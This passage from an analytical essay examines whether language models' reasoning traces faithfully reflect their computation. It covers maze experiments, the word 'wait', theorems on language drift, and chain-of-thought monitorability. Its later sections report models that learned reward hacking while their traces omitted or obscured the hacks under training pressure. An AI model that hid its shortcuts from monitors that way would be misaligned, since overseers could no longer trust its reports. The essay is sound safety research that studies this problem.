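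| Test mazes | Trained on Wilson mazes, no traces | Trained on Wilson mazes, correct traces | Trained on Wilson mazes, swapped traces | Trained on Searchformer mazes, correct traces | Trained on Searchformer mazes, swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 10.0 | 79.9 (97.7) | 83.3 (0) | 40.8 (89.0) | 45.8 (0) |
| Kruskal | 6.9 | 83.2 (97.2) | 85.0 (0) | 44.6 (93.0) | 51.0 (0) |
| DFS | 0.0 | 54.0 (92.0) | 52.6 (0) | 19.9 (85.4) | 29.0 (0) |
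| Drunkard's Walk | 0.1 | 0.0 | 11.7 (0) | 62.1 (85.2) | 95.4 (0) |
| Searchformer | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 (0) | 56.2 (81.1) | 89.1 (0) |

The models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace, but they did about as well as the others or better. Repeating the Searchformer experiment with different starting weights or a different shuffle of the traces gave the same ranking.

Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct paths, whether or not their traces were valid, raised accuracy in two models but reduced trace validity in only one. For the model trained on Searchformer mazes with correct traces, accuracy on those mazes rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of correct paths with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. For the corresponding Wilson model, accuracy on Wilson mazes rose by about ten points and validity stayed near 98%.

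Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that the meaning a user would expect traces to have is not the reason they help. Their experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that models trained in this way can benefit from traces without that meaning. The extra tokens may have given the models room to compute, as dots do. Swapped traces also contain correct general information about grids, such as which cells are neighbours, so learning to predict them may have been useful training.

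The experiment doesn't show that a model trained on correct traces ignores what they mean, since that model has different weights. On Wilson mazes, 97.7% of its correct paths came after an error-free trace, so the paper's claim of a "pronounced lack of correlation" between correct answers and valid traces is too strong for familiar mazes. Giving this model another maze's trace at test time would test more directly whether it uses the content.

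A further experiment suggests that the content can matter. The researchers trained models on 50,000 Wilson mazes with varying proportions of swapped traces. Accuracy fell as the proportion rose, then recovered as it approached 100%. They infer that consistency matters and correctness doesn't. But if a model made no use of correct traces, adding some wrong ones should have done little harm. A model may learn to rely on traces when they are reliable and to ignore their content when all of them are swapped.

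The models trained on correct traces also provide some evidence against the use condition. Across the five types of maze, about half of the Wilson model's traces followed the rules of A* to the end. In roughly one in six of these, the trace implied a usable path but the model gave a different one.

None of these models had been trained on any human text. "Create" and "close" were two of 944 symbols, and the models learned their uses only from the maze data. A model pretrained on English already has many associations for such words, and further training might build on them.

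### The same test on a pretrained model

Valmeekam and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a pretrained model, on 50,000 Wilson mazes with the A* traces written in English sentences. These are the percentages of correct paths:

| Fine-tuning data | Wilson | Kruskal | DFS | Drunkard's Walk | Searchformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paths only | 99.7 | 98.5 | 78.2 | 61.5 | 0.2 |
| Correct traces | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.3 | 53.4 | 6.0 |
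| Swapped traces | 98.0 | 98.2 | 76.6 | 38.1 | 0.7 |

They consider this largely consistent with the earlier results, because fine-tuning on swapped traces raised accuracy far above the original model's, which was only 1.3% on Wilson mazes. But fine-tuning on paths alone did too. Compared with paths alone, swapped traces raised accuracy on only one type of maze, from 0.2% to 0.7%, and lowered it considerably on Drunkard's Walk. On DFS mazes, correct traces raised accuracy from 78.2% to 99.3%, while swapped traces didn't help.

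So on the maze types where traces clearly helped the pretrained model, they had to belong to the maze being solved. The evidence is thin, because accuracy on two maze types was already close to 100% without traces, and correct traces made the model worse on Drunkard's Walk. Qwen may also have already trained on mazes. Still, the small models' result, that irrelevant traces help as much as relevant ones, didn't hold for Qwen.

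### Passages that nobody can read

Some traces from large models contain text that makes no sense to readers. A commenter on *The unintelligibility is ours*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, quotes OpenAI's o3 as writing "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". The commenter doubts that this is more efficient than English, since an efficient language wouldn't repeat a word. They think o3's writing drifted because nothing in training kept it close to human style. Drift is plausible, but the repetition doesn't show that the text is useless, since the dots of Pfau and colleagues were also repetitive and their model needed them.

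Arun Jose's *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025) is the best-known attempt to measure such passages. In one part of the study, DeepSeek-R1 answered 100 GPQA Diamond questions three times each, without seeing the answer choices, and GPT-4o scored how hard each trace was to read. The traces averaged 4.3, and some were complete gibberish.

That result has not held up. R1's weights are public, so different companies host the model, and the blogger nostalgebraist repeated the experiment with another host in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*. The average score fell to 2.3. None of the new traces scored above 5, whereas about a fifth of the original ones had scored 7 or more. The share of wrong answers fell from 40.3% to 28.8% overall, and from 78% to 48% on the questions that had produced the least readable traces. Much of the gibberish therefore seems to have come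 from a faulty installation of R1, not from a private language that R1 had learned in training.

Jose replied that the rerun was convincing and that the paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims, but still thought its other results suggested that models get some use out of illegible text. Nostalgebraist had shown only that R1 did better when its reasoning was readable, and a garbled passage could be worse than English but better than nothing. To test this, researchers can delete the unreadable passage and have the model answer from the rest. If accuracy drops, the passage contributed something, though researchers still wouldn't know whether the model used it as a code or as room to compute. Nostalgebraist suspected that R1's gibberish contributed almost nothing, but hadn't tested this.

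Jose had also compared readable and unreadable traces for the same question, using 100 attempts at each of 100 questions. Overall, readability had very little connection with getting the answer right, but on many individual questions readable traces led to the right answer either more or less often than unreadable ones.

### A trace that helps another model

Pal and colleagues found that models often reach the same answer when they read the same trace, but their experiment didn't show which part of the trace the models used. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) argue that researchers should assess reasoning models partly by how their traces affect weaker models, because safety monitoring and training on another model's output both depend on legible traces.

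*Reasoning that Travels* measured how much a weaker model gains as it reads more of a stronger model's trace. Three stronger models wrote traces, and four weaker ones received the first tenth, the first two tenths and so on. The weaker model either had to answer immediately or could continue reasoning from where the trace stopped. With complete traces, the weaker models scored within half a percentage point of the stronger ones on AIME and MMLU-Pro, and within four points on a set of logic-grid puzzles. On their own, they did much worse. The weakest, Qwen3-0.6B, solved about 16% of the AIME problems, while the models whose traces it read solved between 70% and 84%.

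Much of that gain is weak evidence about reasoning. When a weaker model had to answer an AIME problem immediately, 94.5% of its first correct answers came only once the trace had stated the answer. When it could continue reasoning, 88% came before the trace stated the answer. The most informative cases are 494 partial traces that didn't yet contain the answer but enabled a weaker model to solve a problem it couldn't solve alone. A language model classified 47% of these traces as offering an approach to the problem, such as a useful equation or a way to split it into cases, and another 47% as offering intermediate results. The researchers agreed with 42 of the 50 labels they checked.

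A model with different weights could therefore use at least part of what those traces contained, so their benefit probably didn't come mainly from a code private to one model. People and models may still read the traces differently, because similar models could share a code. For example, one copy of the function that adds ten to the Catalan numbers could take over from another copy halfway and finish correctly, while a person would misread every number.

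Language models can acquire such shared conventions in several ways. Two of the three models that wrote traces and two of the four that received them belong to the Qwen family, and all seven had been trained to reason. A third receiver, a Llama model, had been trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. Models from different companies may also have learned from overlapping collections of traces. If they all picked up the same unusual use of "check", traces that used the word that way would transfer easily between them.

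Transfer would be better evidence of ordinary meaning if the receiver were a person or a model that had never trained on reasoning traces. A researcher could also alter a statement in the trace and see whether the receiver's answer changes in the way the statement's ordinary English meaning implies. A code seems less likely the more technical the shared content is, because an equation that helps several models solve a problem has to be correct for that problem under whatever reading they give it, while words such as "wait" don't have that constraint.

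### The word "wait"

Reasoning models often write "wait" before they go back over a step. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) traced the word through the training of many open models by counting it in the models' solutions to mathematics problems.

OLMo-3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers released its intermediate versions, used "wait" at most 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens after the main stage of pretraining. The rate was 4.03 after mid-training, a later stage with more selected data that included reasoning traces. Fine-tuning on traces also led 13 of 14 models that hadn't used the word before to start writing it.

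Kou and colleagues examined 18 runs that applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model that hardly used "wait". Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but the word stayed rare in 17 of the runs. One 32-billion-parameter model went from 10.8% to 91.4% accuracy and wrote "wait" four times in 2.4 million tokens. Models can therefore improve greatly without using the word, and its appearance in a trace isn't evidence that reinforcement learning taught the model to reconsider.

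Where a model already used the word "wait", the effect of reinforcement learning depended on the method. In the released OLMo-3 run that started directly from the pretrained model, the word's rate rose from 4.9 to a peak of 17.0 per 1,000 tokens and ended at 12.4. The share of uses written "Wait," with a capital and a comma, fell from 89% to 37.5%. Repetitions such as "Wait, wait" became more common, and sentences that began with the word shrank from 11.8 words to 6.1. In one problem, the early model wrote "Wait, that can't be right." and the final one wrote "Wait, 2 is 2/1.", which only restates a correct value.

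The rate hardly changed when reinforcement learning followed supervised fine-tuning. In another experiment, Kou and colleagues taught a small Qwen model to use "wait" by fine-tuning it on 512 traces, then applied their own version of reinforcement learning. The rate of "wait" fell from 7.5 per 1,000 tokens to zero, while accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%. The word also disappeared when they allowed longer answers, so the length limit doesn't explain this.

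Counting can't show whether "wait" still has anything to do with mistakes. To test this, the researchers took the beginning of a correct solution and made a copy with one arithmetic error. They had the model continue from each version and recorded whether "wait" appeared within two sentences. The hit rate is how often it appeared after an error, and the false-alarm rate is how often it appeared when there was none. They combined the two as

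d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations. A d′ of zero means that the word is equally common with and without an error. The OLMo-3 run gave these results:

| | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 47.1% | 73.7% |
| False-alarm rate | 19.9% | 25.4% |
| d′ | 0.77 | 1.29 |

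Kou and colleagues predicted that "wait" would lose its connection with errors as it became more frequent, much as common expressions in human languages lose some of their original meaning. Instead, the connection grew stronger, which fits Boppana and colleagues' finding that models reconsider more often when a probe indicates uncertainty. But the model also became more likely to write "wait" when nothing was wrong.

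The word "wait" carries information about mistakes, but most uses in an ordinary trace may still be false alarms. If one step in twenty contains an error and the rates in the table apply, only about 11% of uses in the early model and 13% in the final one would follow an error.

In this run, the word kept its function while its form, frequency and threshold changed. Its function was also fairly steady when reinforcement learning followed fine-tuning. The researchers tested those models with a wider group of expressions that included "hmm" and "actually", and d′ went from 0.82 to 1.02 in the 7-billion-parameter version and from 0.97 to 0.86 in a 32-billion one. This is evidence of stability for one kind of signal within one family of models. The tests covered only arithmetic errors, and each series came from a single training run. The early measurements would also have poorly predicted how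 readily the final OLMo-3 model writes the word, so researchers need to repeat the test after further training.

The test shows what tends to come before "wait", while the use condition concerns how the word affects the computation that follows. Kou and colleagues tried to measure this effect by inserting either "Wait," or the neutral "Next," after a correct step. According to a language model that judged the continuations, the final OLMo-3 model revised the step 20.8% of the time after "Wait," and 5.5% after "Next,". Before reinforcement learning, the figures were 11.7% and 5.0%. But in a check against human experts, the judge found only about 27% of the real revisions. A separate measure, which looked for changed values in the working, found no difference between the two words, but only 5 of the 50 changes checked were real. The researchers call the experiment inconclusive, so it remains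 unclear whether writing "wait" makes the model more likely to reconsider the step or whether it would have done so anyway.

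## Whether training guarantees that words keep their meaning

In the training run that Kou and colleagues followed, "wait" still signaled arithmetic errors at the end. Anyone who uses the word to spot mistakes will want to know whether that will hold after the next round of training.

A guarantee that words keep their meaning could have one of three strengths. An architectural guarantee would cover every transformer that writes a reasoning trace and reads it back, whatever its weights. A guarantee from the training objective would cover every model that scores well on that objective. An observed regularity is much weaker. It means that researchers found words kept their meaning in the models they checked, but the next model may be different.

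### Swapping two words inside a model

A thought experiment shows that the architecture doesn't guarantee that words keep their meaning. Suppose a trained model uses "so" and "wait" in the usual way, each word is a single token, and we swap the two words' rows of numbers in both the embedding table and the unembedding. Wherever the old model would have written "so", the new one writes "wait" with the same probability. When it reads "wait" back, it gets the vector that used to belong to "so", so all its later activations are the same as before. It might end the divisor problem with "The remainder is 0, wait the answer is 21", where "wait" introduces a conclusion.

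The two models give the same answers with the same probabilities as long as neither word occurs in the question or the final answer. Both are ordinary transformers, so the design allows the second one. Numbers would be harder to swap because they also appear in questions and answers. The model would have to convert them when reading the question and again when writing the answer, like the shifted Catalan function of Levy and colleagues.

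In this example, both models earn the same reward for correct answers, so RLVR favors neither, but supervised fine-tuning on English traces favors the original model. The swapped model gives a low probability to "so" where people write it, and fine-tuning it on these traces would raise that probability and undo the swap.

### Three theorems about drift

Sullivan and Koller prove general versions of this contrast in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026). They define language drift as movement away from human usage. Their mild example is a sentence in the style of Anthropic's Claude models, "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", which means that only owners can merge. Their severe example is a GPT-5 trace that contains fragments such as "Ear illusions."

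To measure drift, they write x for the prompt, z for the trace and y for the answer. P is the distribution of human language, which nobody can compute but which they treat as fixed, and π is the model. Then

LD(π) = the average, over prompts x, of D[ P(z, y | x) ‖ π(z, y | x) ],

where D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence that Bogdan and colleagues used to measure the importance of a sentence. For a set of possible outcomes o,

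D[ P ‖ π ] = Σ P(o) × ln( P(o) / π(o) ).

Suppose people continue a certain sentence with "so" half the time and with "therefore" the other half. If the model does the same, the divergence is zero. If it writes "so" 90% of the time and "therefore" 10%, the divergence is

0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.1) = −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51.

When the model's probabilities are 99% and 1%, the measure is 1.61, and it grows without limit as the probability of "therefore" approaches zero. Sullivan and Koller put the human distribution first, so their measure becomes large when a model stops writing things that people write. If the model's distribution came first, the 99% model would score 0.64, and no model could score above 0.69.

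They represent an RLVR run as any sequence of checkpoints π₀, …, πₙ in which the expected reward R, the average probability of the correct answer, never falls. *Theorem 1* is that such runs have no upper limit on drift:

sup LD(πₙ) = ∞,

where "sup" is the least upper bound over all possible runs that start from π₀. To prove it, they pick for each problem the trace z* that people are least likely to write, and imagine a model π* that always writes z* followed by the best answer. They then mix it with the starting model:

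πₙ = 1/(n + 1) × π₀ + n/(n + 1) × π*.

The reward never falls as n grows, because no model gets a higher reward than π*. But the probability of every trace except z* approaches zero, so the drift grows without limit.

For supervised fine-tuning, they require that the cross-entropy never rises. This is the average of −ln π(z, y | x) over the training distribution, and it is high when the model gives the training examples a low probability. *Theorem 2* is that there is a finite number γ, which depends on the starting model and the data but not on the length of training, such that

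sup LD(πₙ) ≤ γ.

Sullivan and Koller assume that the training distribution gives every possible text a nonzero probability. If the model's probability π for any text approached zero, −ln π would grow without limit and eventually push the cross-entropy above its starting value. Fine-tuning therefore can't reduce the probability of anything people write to zero.

*Theorem 3* concerns what happens when developers limit drift during RLVR. For every limit ε ≥ 0 there is a larger limit δ such that

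(highest R among models with LD ≤ δ) > (highest R among models with LD ≤ ε).

The proof starts from a perfect model, which never gives a wrong answer. Its drift is infinite because people sometimes give one. The proof then mixes a little of the perfect model into the best model within the limit ε. The mixture earns a higher reward than any model within the limit, so it must lie outside.

### What counts as drift

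Sullivan and Koller's theorems are too weak to support their conclusion that the monitorability of traces "cannot be improved without harming performance" when developers use RLVR to give models new abilities.

Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that Theorem 1 concerns what RLVR permits rather than what it causes. The sequence of distributions in the proof was constructed for the purpose, and real training may never produce anything close to it. They cite evidence that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the starting model, and they accept that a particular fine-tuning run may drift further than an RLVR run on the same task.

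The definition of drift raises a bigger problem. Suppose that people get the divisor problem right 90% of the time. One model writes only what people write when they get it right, except that once in 10,000 attempts it reproduces a typical human mistake. Its drift is

0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.9999) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.0001) = 0.60.

If the first model makes a mistake only once in a million attempts, its drift is 1.06, and if it never makes one, its drift is infinite. Either way, everything it writes is ordinary English, used in the ordinary way. A second model writes as people do in half its attempts and produces gibberish in the other half. Its drift is lower, about 0.69, because it still writes everything that people write, just half as often.

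This weakens Theorem 1 less than Theorem 3. A model could also reach unlimited drift by always writing the same clear solution to each problem, so Theorem 1 alone doesn't show that unreadable text is possible. But the swapped words show, without any measure of drift, that a model can use a word in two different ways and get the same reward for correct answers.

Theorem 3 depends heavily on how language drift is measured. Sullivan and Koller grant that the divergence can come entirely from the answers, with no change in the traces, but they still count this as language drift. Their example is a problem that people mostly get wrong. If a model kept writing the usual human traces but gave the right answer, wrong working would lead to right answers, and the working would no longer mean what it did. However, the model could instead write the rare correct human solutions far more often. This would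 change the distribution of its traces a great deal, but no word would have to change its meaning.

The theorem also doesn't determine how much reward a model would lose under a limit on drift. In the divisor example, a limit of 0.60 still allows a model to be right 99.99% of the time. If people solved a problem only 1% of the time, a model would need a drift of about 9 to reach the same accuracy, but it could do so using only solutions that people might write. Sullivan and Koller say they haven't established how steep the trade-off is, and that very little drift is probably enough for some combinations of task and model.

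Theorem 2 offers less protection than it seems to, because its bound γ is finite but may be enormous. γ depends on the largest ratio between the human probability of a text and its probability in the training distribution. This ratio can be huge if the training data is a collection of mathematics solutions, which gives almost no probability to most of what people could write. A run that satisfies the definition could end with a model that writes gibberish half the time, if the starting model matched the training data even less well, as it almost certainly would over whole traces. Real fine-tuning would normally remove the gibberish, but only because it keeps lowering the cross-entropy, which the theorem doesn't require.

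A bound on drift doesn't secure the use condition either. When a researcher changes 147 to 148 in a trace, the altered line is one that people rarely write, so whatever the model does next hardly affects the drift, which is an average. If the drift were zero, the model would have to continue from the altered line as a person would, because P gives every text some probability, but no bound above zero ensures this.

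The report condition can fail even at zero drift. People sometimes give reasons that had nothing to do with their decision, and a model that matched human writing perfectly would do the same. Two models can also give the same probabilities to every text but compute them differently. The models that Valmeekam and colleagues trained on swapped maze traces kept to the vocabulary of their training data, but their traces were unrelated to the path they were supposed to find.

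### New tasks and separate runs

The theorems don't predict when drift will occur, so Sullivan and Koller hypothesize that it depends on whether the model can already solve the task some of the time. If it can, reinforcement learning only has to make the successful behaviour more common. If it can't, training has to discover new behaviour, and the model's language may change as a side effect because the reward doesn't discourage such changes.

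To test this, they trained three pretrained models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. Each model had five runs of RLVR and five of supervised fine-tuning on written solutions. They chose weak models so that even school problems would be new to the models.

They couldn't measure LD directly, so they measured how well other models could follow the traces. They cut off each trace at ten points, from the beginning to 90% of the way through. Three small chat models then tried to guess the final answer from the partial trace without seeing the question. A guess counted as correct if it matched the final answer of the model that wrote the trace, even if that answer was wrong. In a second version, they replaced the chat models with sister runs, which started from the same pretrained model and had the same kind of training but a different random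 seed.

Each gap in the table is the area between the two curves of reader agreement. A negative gap means that readers did worse on RLVR traces than on fine-tuned ones.

| Pretrained model | Accuracy before training | After RLVR | After fine-tuning | Gap for outside readers | Gap for sister runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 | −0.17 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 | −0.09 |
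| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61% | 79% | 63% | +0.02 | +0.56 |

Before training, the models went on to make up new questions after answering, so the program often checked the wrong answer. The first column therefore also counts problems where the model's first answer was right. By this count, Qwen could already solve most of the problems, and about two-thirds of its improvement under RLVR came from learning to stop. Llama and Gemma had to learn much more, and only their RLVR traces became harder to follow than the fine-tuned ones. The pattern held when Sullivan and Koller compared checkpoints of similar accuracy.

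These results fit the hypothesis, but they come from three models and one collection of problems. The task was new to every model except Qwen, which also differs from the other two in other respects, including its pretraining data. The measure also depends on more than language, since a trace that leaves the deciding calculation until the end is harder to predict even if every word in it is clear.

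Traces in the paper's appendix illustrate what changed. After RLVR, Llama had to work out the price of grooming a dog with a 30% discount on $100. It wrote "The total cost of the dog is $100", subtracted $30 and correctly gave the cost of grooming as $70. In another trace, it wrote that Siobhan has 2 fewer jewels than Aaron, "which is 2 - 25 = 23". Gemma had to work out how many friends Lily and Amy made in total, given that Lily made 50 and Amy made 20 more than Lily. It correctly gave Amy 70, but then wrote "Lily's total friends is 50 + 50 = 100 friends" and added 20 to get 120, the right total.

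The arithmetic in these traces leads to the right answer, but some of the words and symbols are wrong if taken literally. The model may have begun to use them differently, or it may just make careless mistakes that don't affect the result. A researcher could test this by changing the 25 in the jewels example to 30. If the model treats "2 − 30" as 30 minus 2, it should write 28. Sullivan and Koller don't report such a test.

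They checked whether the models needed their traces by replacing each trace with one of similar length from another question. The maze experiments didn't include this test. The probability of the original answer fell in every run, by an average of 0.69 in one of the Llama runs. So the models weren't using their traces only as room for extra computation. However, a model that used a private code would also do worse with a trace from another question.

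Sullivan and Koller conclude from the results for sister runs that each RLVR run of Llama and Gemma drifted in its own direction. If so, a developer couldn't count on a model with the same training to read another model's traces. A simpler explanation is possible, though. The fine-tuned runs all imitated the same written solutions, so they would easily predict one another's traces, whereas the RLVR runs had no common text to imitate. The readers also differed, since fine-tuned models read fine-tuned traces and RLVR models read RLVR traces. The evidence for separate languages would be stronger if each run could follow its own traces much better than its sister runs could.

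Clearer evidence of changed meanings comes from a 2020 experiment that Sullivan and Koller mention. Lazaridou and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train language models to play referential games, in which one model describes something and another has to identify it, and the meanings of some words shifted. The reward depends on whether the second model identifies the right thing, so the two can succeed with any convention they share. A reasoning model is in a similar position, because the same weights write the trace and read it back. But the models in the games were much smaller and of an older design than today's reasoning models, so the result shows only that reinforcement learning can change what words mean.

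### Penalties on the trace

Developers can add a term to the training objective that scores the trace itself. DeepSeek did this after training R1-Zero by reinforcement learning without first fine-tuning it on traces. It reported that R1-Zero had "poor readability and language mixing", in particular switches between English and Chinese. For the successor, R1, DeepSeek based part of the reward on keeping to one language. According to Sullivan and Koller, this made the traces easier to read but lowered performance.

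Mixing languages doesn't necessarily change what words mean. A bilingual reader can follow a trace that switches to Chinese halfway through a sentence, and Sullivan and Koller point out that bilingual people switch languages too. They consider R1's loss of performance when kept to one language consistent with Theorem 3, but the theorem would hold equally for a model that never mixed languages. Adding a second objective can also slow progress on the first for many reasons. The result is better evidence of a practical loss than the theorem is, but it doesn't show how much performance R1 would lose if it had to use words with their ordinary meanings.

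Another common measure is a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the model's text diverges from what the starting model would write. The penalty usually puts the trained model's distribution first, the reverse of Sullivan and Koller's order, so it is largest for text that the starting model would almost never write. This should discourage gibberish, but it doesn't ensure that the trace describes the model's computation.

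In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, for example, Sid Black and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute trained Olmo-3 and GPT-OSS models on programming problems, according to *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*. The models learned reward hacking, which means earning the reward by a shortcut without doing the task properly. In the runs with a KL penalty, their traces described a real attempt to solve the problem even when they were hacking. One possible reason is that the starting model would normally write about solving the problem, so a trace that openly planned a hack would have incurred a larger penalty.

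Letting the reward depend on the content of a trace can have a similar effect. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives an example. Google analysed an existing small run, not part of any production model, to estimate how training affects the chain of thought.

During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the traces, while features of the model's solutions that indicate hacking became 26% more common. Someone reading only the traces might have concluded that the model was hacking less. The share of hacks it failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

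If the features of the solutions are a fair guide to the number of hacks, silent hacks roughly quadrupled, while hacks that the model mentioned fell by only about 10%. So mentioned hacks fell far less than the steep fall in hacking words suggests. Even at the end, the model mentioned nearly two-thirds of its hacks.

A model can avoid a penalty on its reasoning by no longer taking shortcuts or by no longer writing about them. If the penalty depends on what the trace says, both work equally well, and the second lets the model keep any reward the shortcut earns. Google tested whether pressure on the reasoning made the model mention hacks less often by comparing the run with a similar one in which the grader could no longer see the thoughts. In that run, the model kept mentioning hacks at about the same rate throughout. This is good evidence that the pressure caused the decline, though it rests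 on one comparison between small runs.

Google's result bears mainly on the report condition. The traces increasingly left out something the model was doing, but the figures don't show that any words took on a new meaning. The model may have used every remaining word in the ordinary way. To find out whether a phrase such as "handle the special case" had become a code for hacking, researchers would have to check whether it appeared mostly before hacks that the trace didn't mention, and whether changing the phrase prevented those hacks.

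Training pressure on reasoning traces doesn't always do measurable damage. OpenAI discovered that the models scoring attempts in some of its training runs had been able to read the reasoning, but it found no sign that this had made the traces less useful for monitoring. *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, by the outside safety group Redwood Research, mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis and notes that Anthropic has had similar accidents. Such grading has little effect on a model's wording if the wording has no discernible link to the score, so the effect probably depends on how often and how much the reasoning changed the graders' scores.

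## Reasons to expect agreement without a guarantee

Sullivan and Koller proved that RLVR permits unlimited language drift, but that doesn't make drift likely. A model can keep using words in the ordinary way even if nothing forces it to, and there are several reasons to expect this from models trained with current methods.

### Habits learned from human text

Before RLVR starts rewarding a reasoning model for correct answers, pretraining has already fitted its weights to a huge amount of text in which people use "so" before a conclusion and "remainder" for a remainder. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) call the result a "natural language prior" and argue that it leads models to use their reasoning traces much as people use language.

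This argument from inheritance assumes that a model reads its own trace with the habits it learned from other text, and that later training changes those habits only if the change pays. A private code would then have to replace a convention that already works, which is hard because the model has to change how it writes and how it reads at the same time. Suppose a model needs to pass a number from one step to the next. Let p be the chance that it adds ten when it writes the number, and q the chance that it subtracts ten when it reads the number back. If the two are independent, the number arrives intact with probability

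pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

An ordinary model has p = q = 0 and always succeeds. The chance of success falls to 82% at p = q = 0.1 and is 100% again at p = q = 1. Rewarding correct answers would push a model that had begun to use the code back to plain numbers, unless p and q were already above one half. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *OpenAI detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* makes a similar point informally, calling natural language a good local optimum for reasoning traces because most pretraining data is written in it.

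The protection is weak where a misreading has little effect on the answer. When Sullivan and Koller's Llama model wrote "2 - 25 = 23", it still got the right number, so the reward didn't penalize the incorrectly written subtraction. A model can also gradually change how it uses a word such as "wait" if few answers depend on that word.

The inheritance argument supports the use condition. The maze experiments are consistent with the argument, because the content of the traces mattered more for the pretrained Qwen3-8B than for the small models that had never trained on human text. But the models also differed in size, so this evidence is suggestive at best. The argument gives much weaker support to the report condition, since people's accounts of their decisions aren't always accurate.

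Korbak and colleagues also explain why the habit might weaken. When developers relied on pretraining followed by human feedback, people had written or judged nearly all the data that shaped a model. Reinforcement learning on outcomes doesn't tie the model to human writing or judgment in this way, and developers may use much more computing power for it in future.

### Computations too long for one pass

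On hard enough problems, a model can't ignore its trace, because a single pass through the layers allows only a limited amount of sequential computation. If it could, the ordinary meanings of the words in the trace would matter little.

Suppose a ball is under the first of five cups, and a model has to follow it through twelve swaps but can manage only four in one pass:

| Swaps | Where the ball goes | Token written |
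|---|---|---|
| 1↔2, 2↔5, 3↔4, 5↔4 | 1, 2, 5, 5, 4 | 4 |
| 1↔3, 4↔3, 3↔2, 2↔5 | 4, 4, 3, 2, 5 | 5 |
| 5↔1, 2↔4, 1↔3, 3↔4 | 5, 1, 1, 3, 4 | 4 (the answer) |

Without the written 5, the last pass would have to follow more swaps than it can. If a researcher changes the 5 to 2, the last four swaps lead to cup 3 instead of cup 4, so the answer depends on the token. But the model could just as well write 14 and 15 for the two intermediate positions and subtract ten when it reads them, or write "fish" for cup 4 and "fig" for cup 5. The limit on each pass forces the model to write something that identifies the position, but it doesn't have to be the cup's actual number.

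The trace also leaves out most of the computation, since it gives two positions and skips the swaps between them. Two neighbouring swaps combine into a single rearrangement, so an extra layer could in principle double the number of swaps the model can follow in one pass, and a deeper model could write out even fewer steps.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this. Without intermediate tokens, a transformer with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision can solve only problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve with a reasonable number of AND, OR and NOT gates. Such circuits cannot tell whether a long string has an odd number of ones. If the transformer can write T intermediate tokens, it can solve any problem that a circuit with T gates can solve.

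In the proof, the model computes one gate at a time. Attention fetches the gate's two inputs from earlier positions, the rest of the layer computes the result, and the model writes it down for later gates to use. In the smallest example, one gate turns the first input into its opposite and another combines that result with the second input using AND. If the inputs are 0 and 1, the model writes 1 and then 1. The proof shows how useful a trace can be, but a reader can't tell from "1, 1" which operations produced it, because that information is in the weights.

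The trace has to grow with the problem. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) find that reasoning steps add little power if their number is proportional to the logarithm of the input's length, but add more on sequential problems if it is proportional to the length itself. Li and colleagues' proof gives a reason why short traces add little. Ten tokens that can each be 0 or 1 have only 1,024 possible combinations, and a wide enough network can work through all of them in parallel without writing any of them out.

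Li and colleagues also trained small transformers to combine a series of rearrangements of five items, much like the cup problem. Without written steps, accuracy mostly stayed around 20%, which is what guessing would give. The researchers gave some models the intermediate results as extra training targets, without letting them read those results back, to check whether the models had merely lacked information during training. Only the models with written steps did well on the rearrangement task. On addition modulo 7, which a network can do in parallel, shallow models with the extra targets did well on inputs of moderate length.

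These results are strong evidence that some problems require written steps, but they don't show where the limit is for a particular commercial model. The theorems concern problems that keep growing while the number of layers stays the same. They also describe what some set of weights could do, not which weights training will produce. In the experiments, the researchers designed the written steps themselves.

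### Useful, readable and fragile

Korbak and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, argue that a transformer must use its reasoning trace as working memory for sufficiently difficult tasks, and that by default the trace is in ordinary language people can understand. They call this combination the externalized reasoning property.

The architecture ensures the first half for problems too hard to solve in one pass, while the second half is a pattern observed in practice. Korbak and colleagues accept that models could in principle give the tokens completely different meanings, and that a trace on a hard task might contain only harmless-looking reasoning while other relevant reasoning stays in the activations.

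A model may tend to think out loud even when it doesn't need to. For example, models that exploit flaws in their reward have written "Let's hack" in their reasoning, although it isn't clear whether they needed to. Such a remark can alert a monitor, but if the model could have done the same thing without writing about it, the absence of a remark is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

Reading traces can still be worthwhile. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, it can be far more effective than watching only a model's actions and outputs. Korbak and colleagues recommend it as an addition to other safety measures. They want developers to measure how monitorable their models are, publish the results, and consider them when deciding what to train or release. If monitorability falls during training, a developer might go back to an earlier checkpoint.

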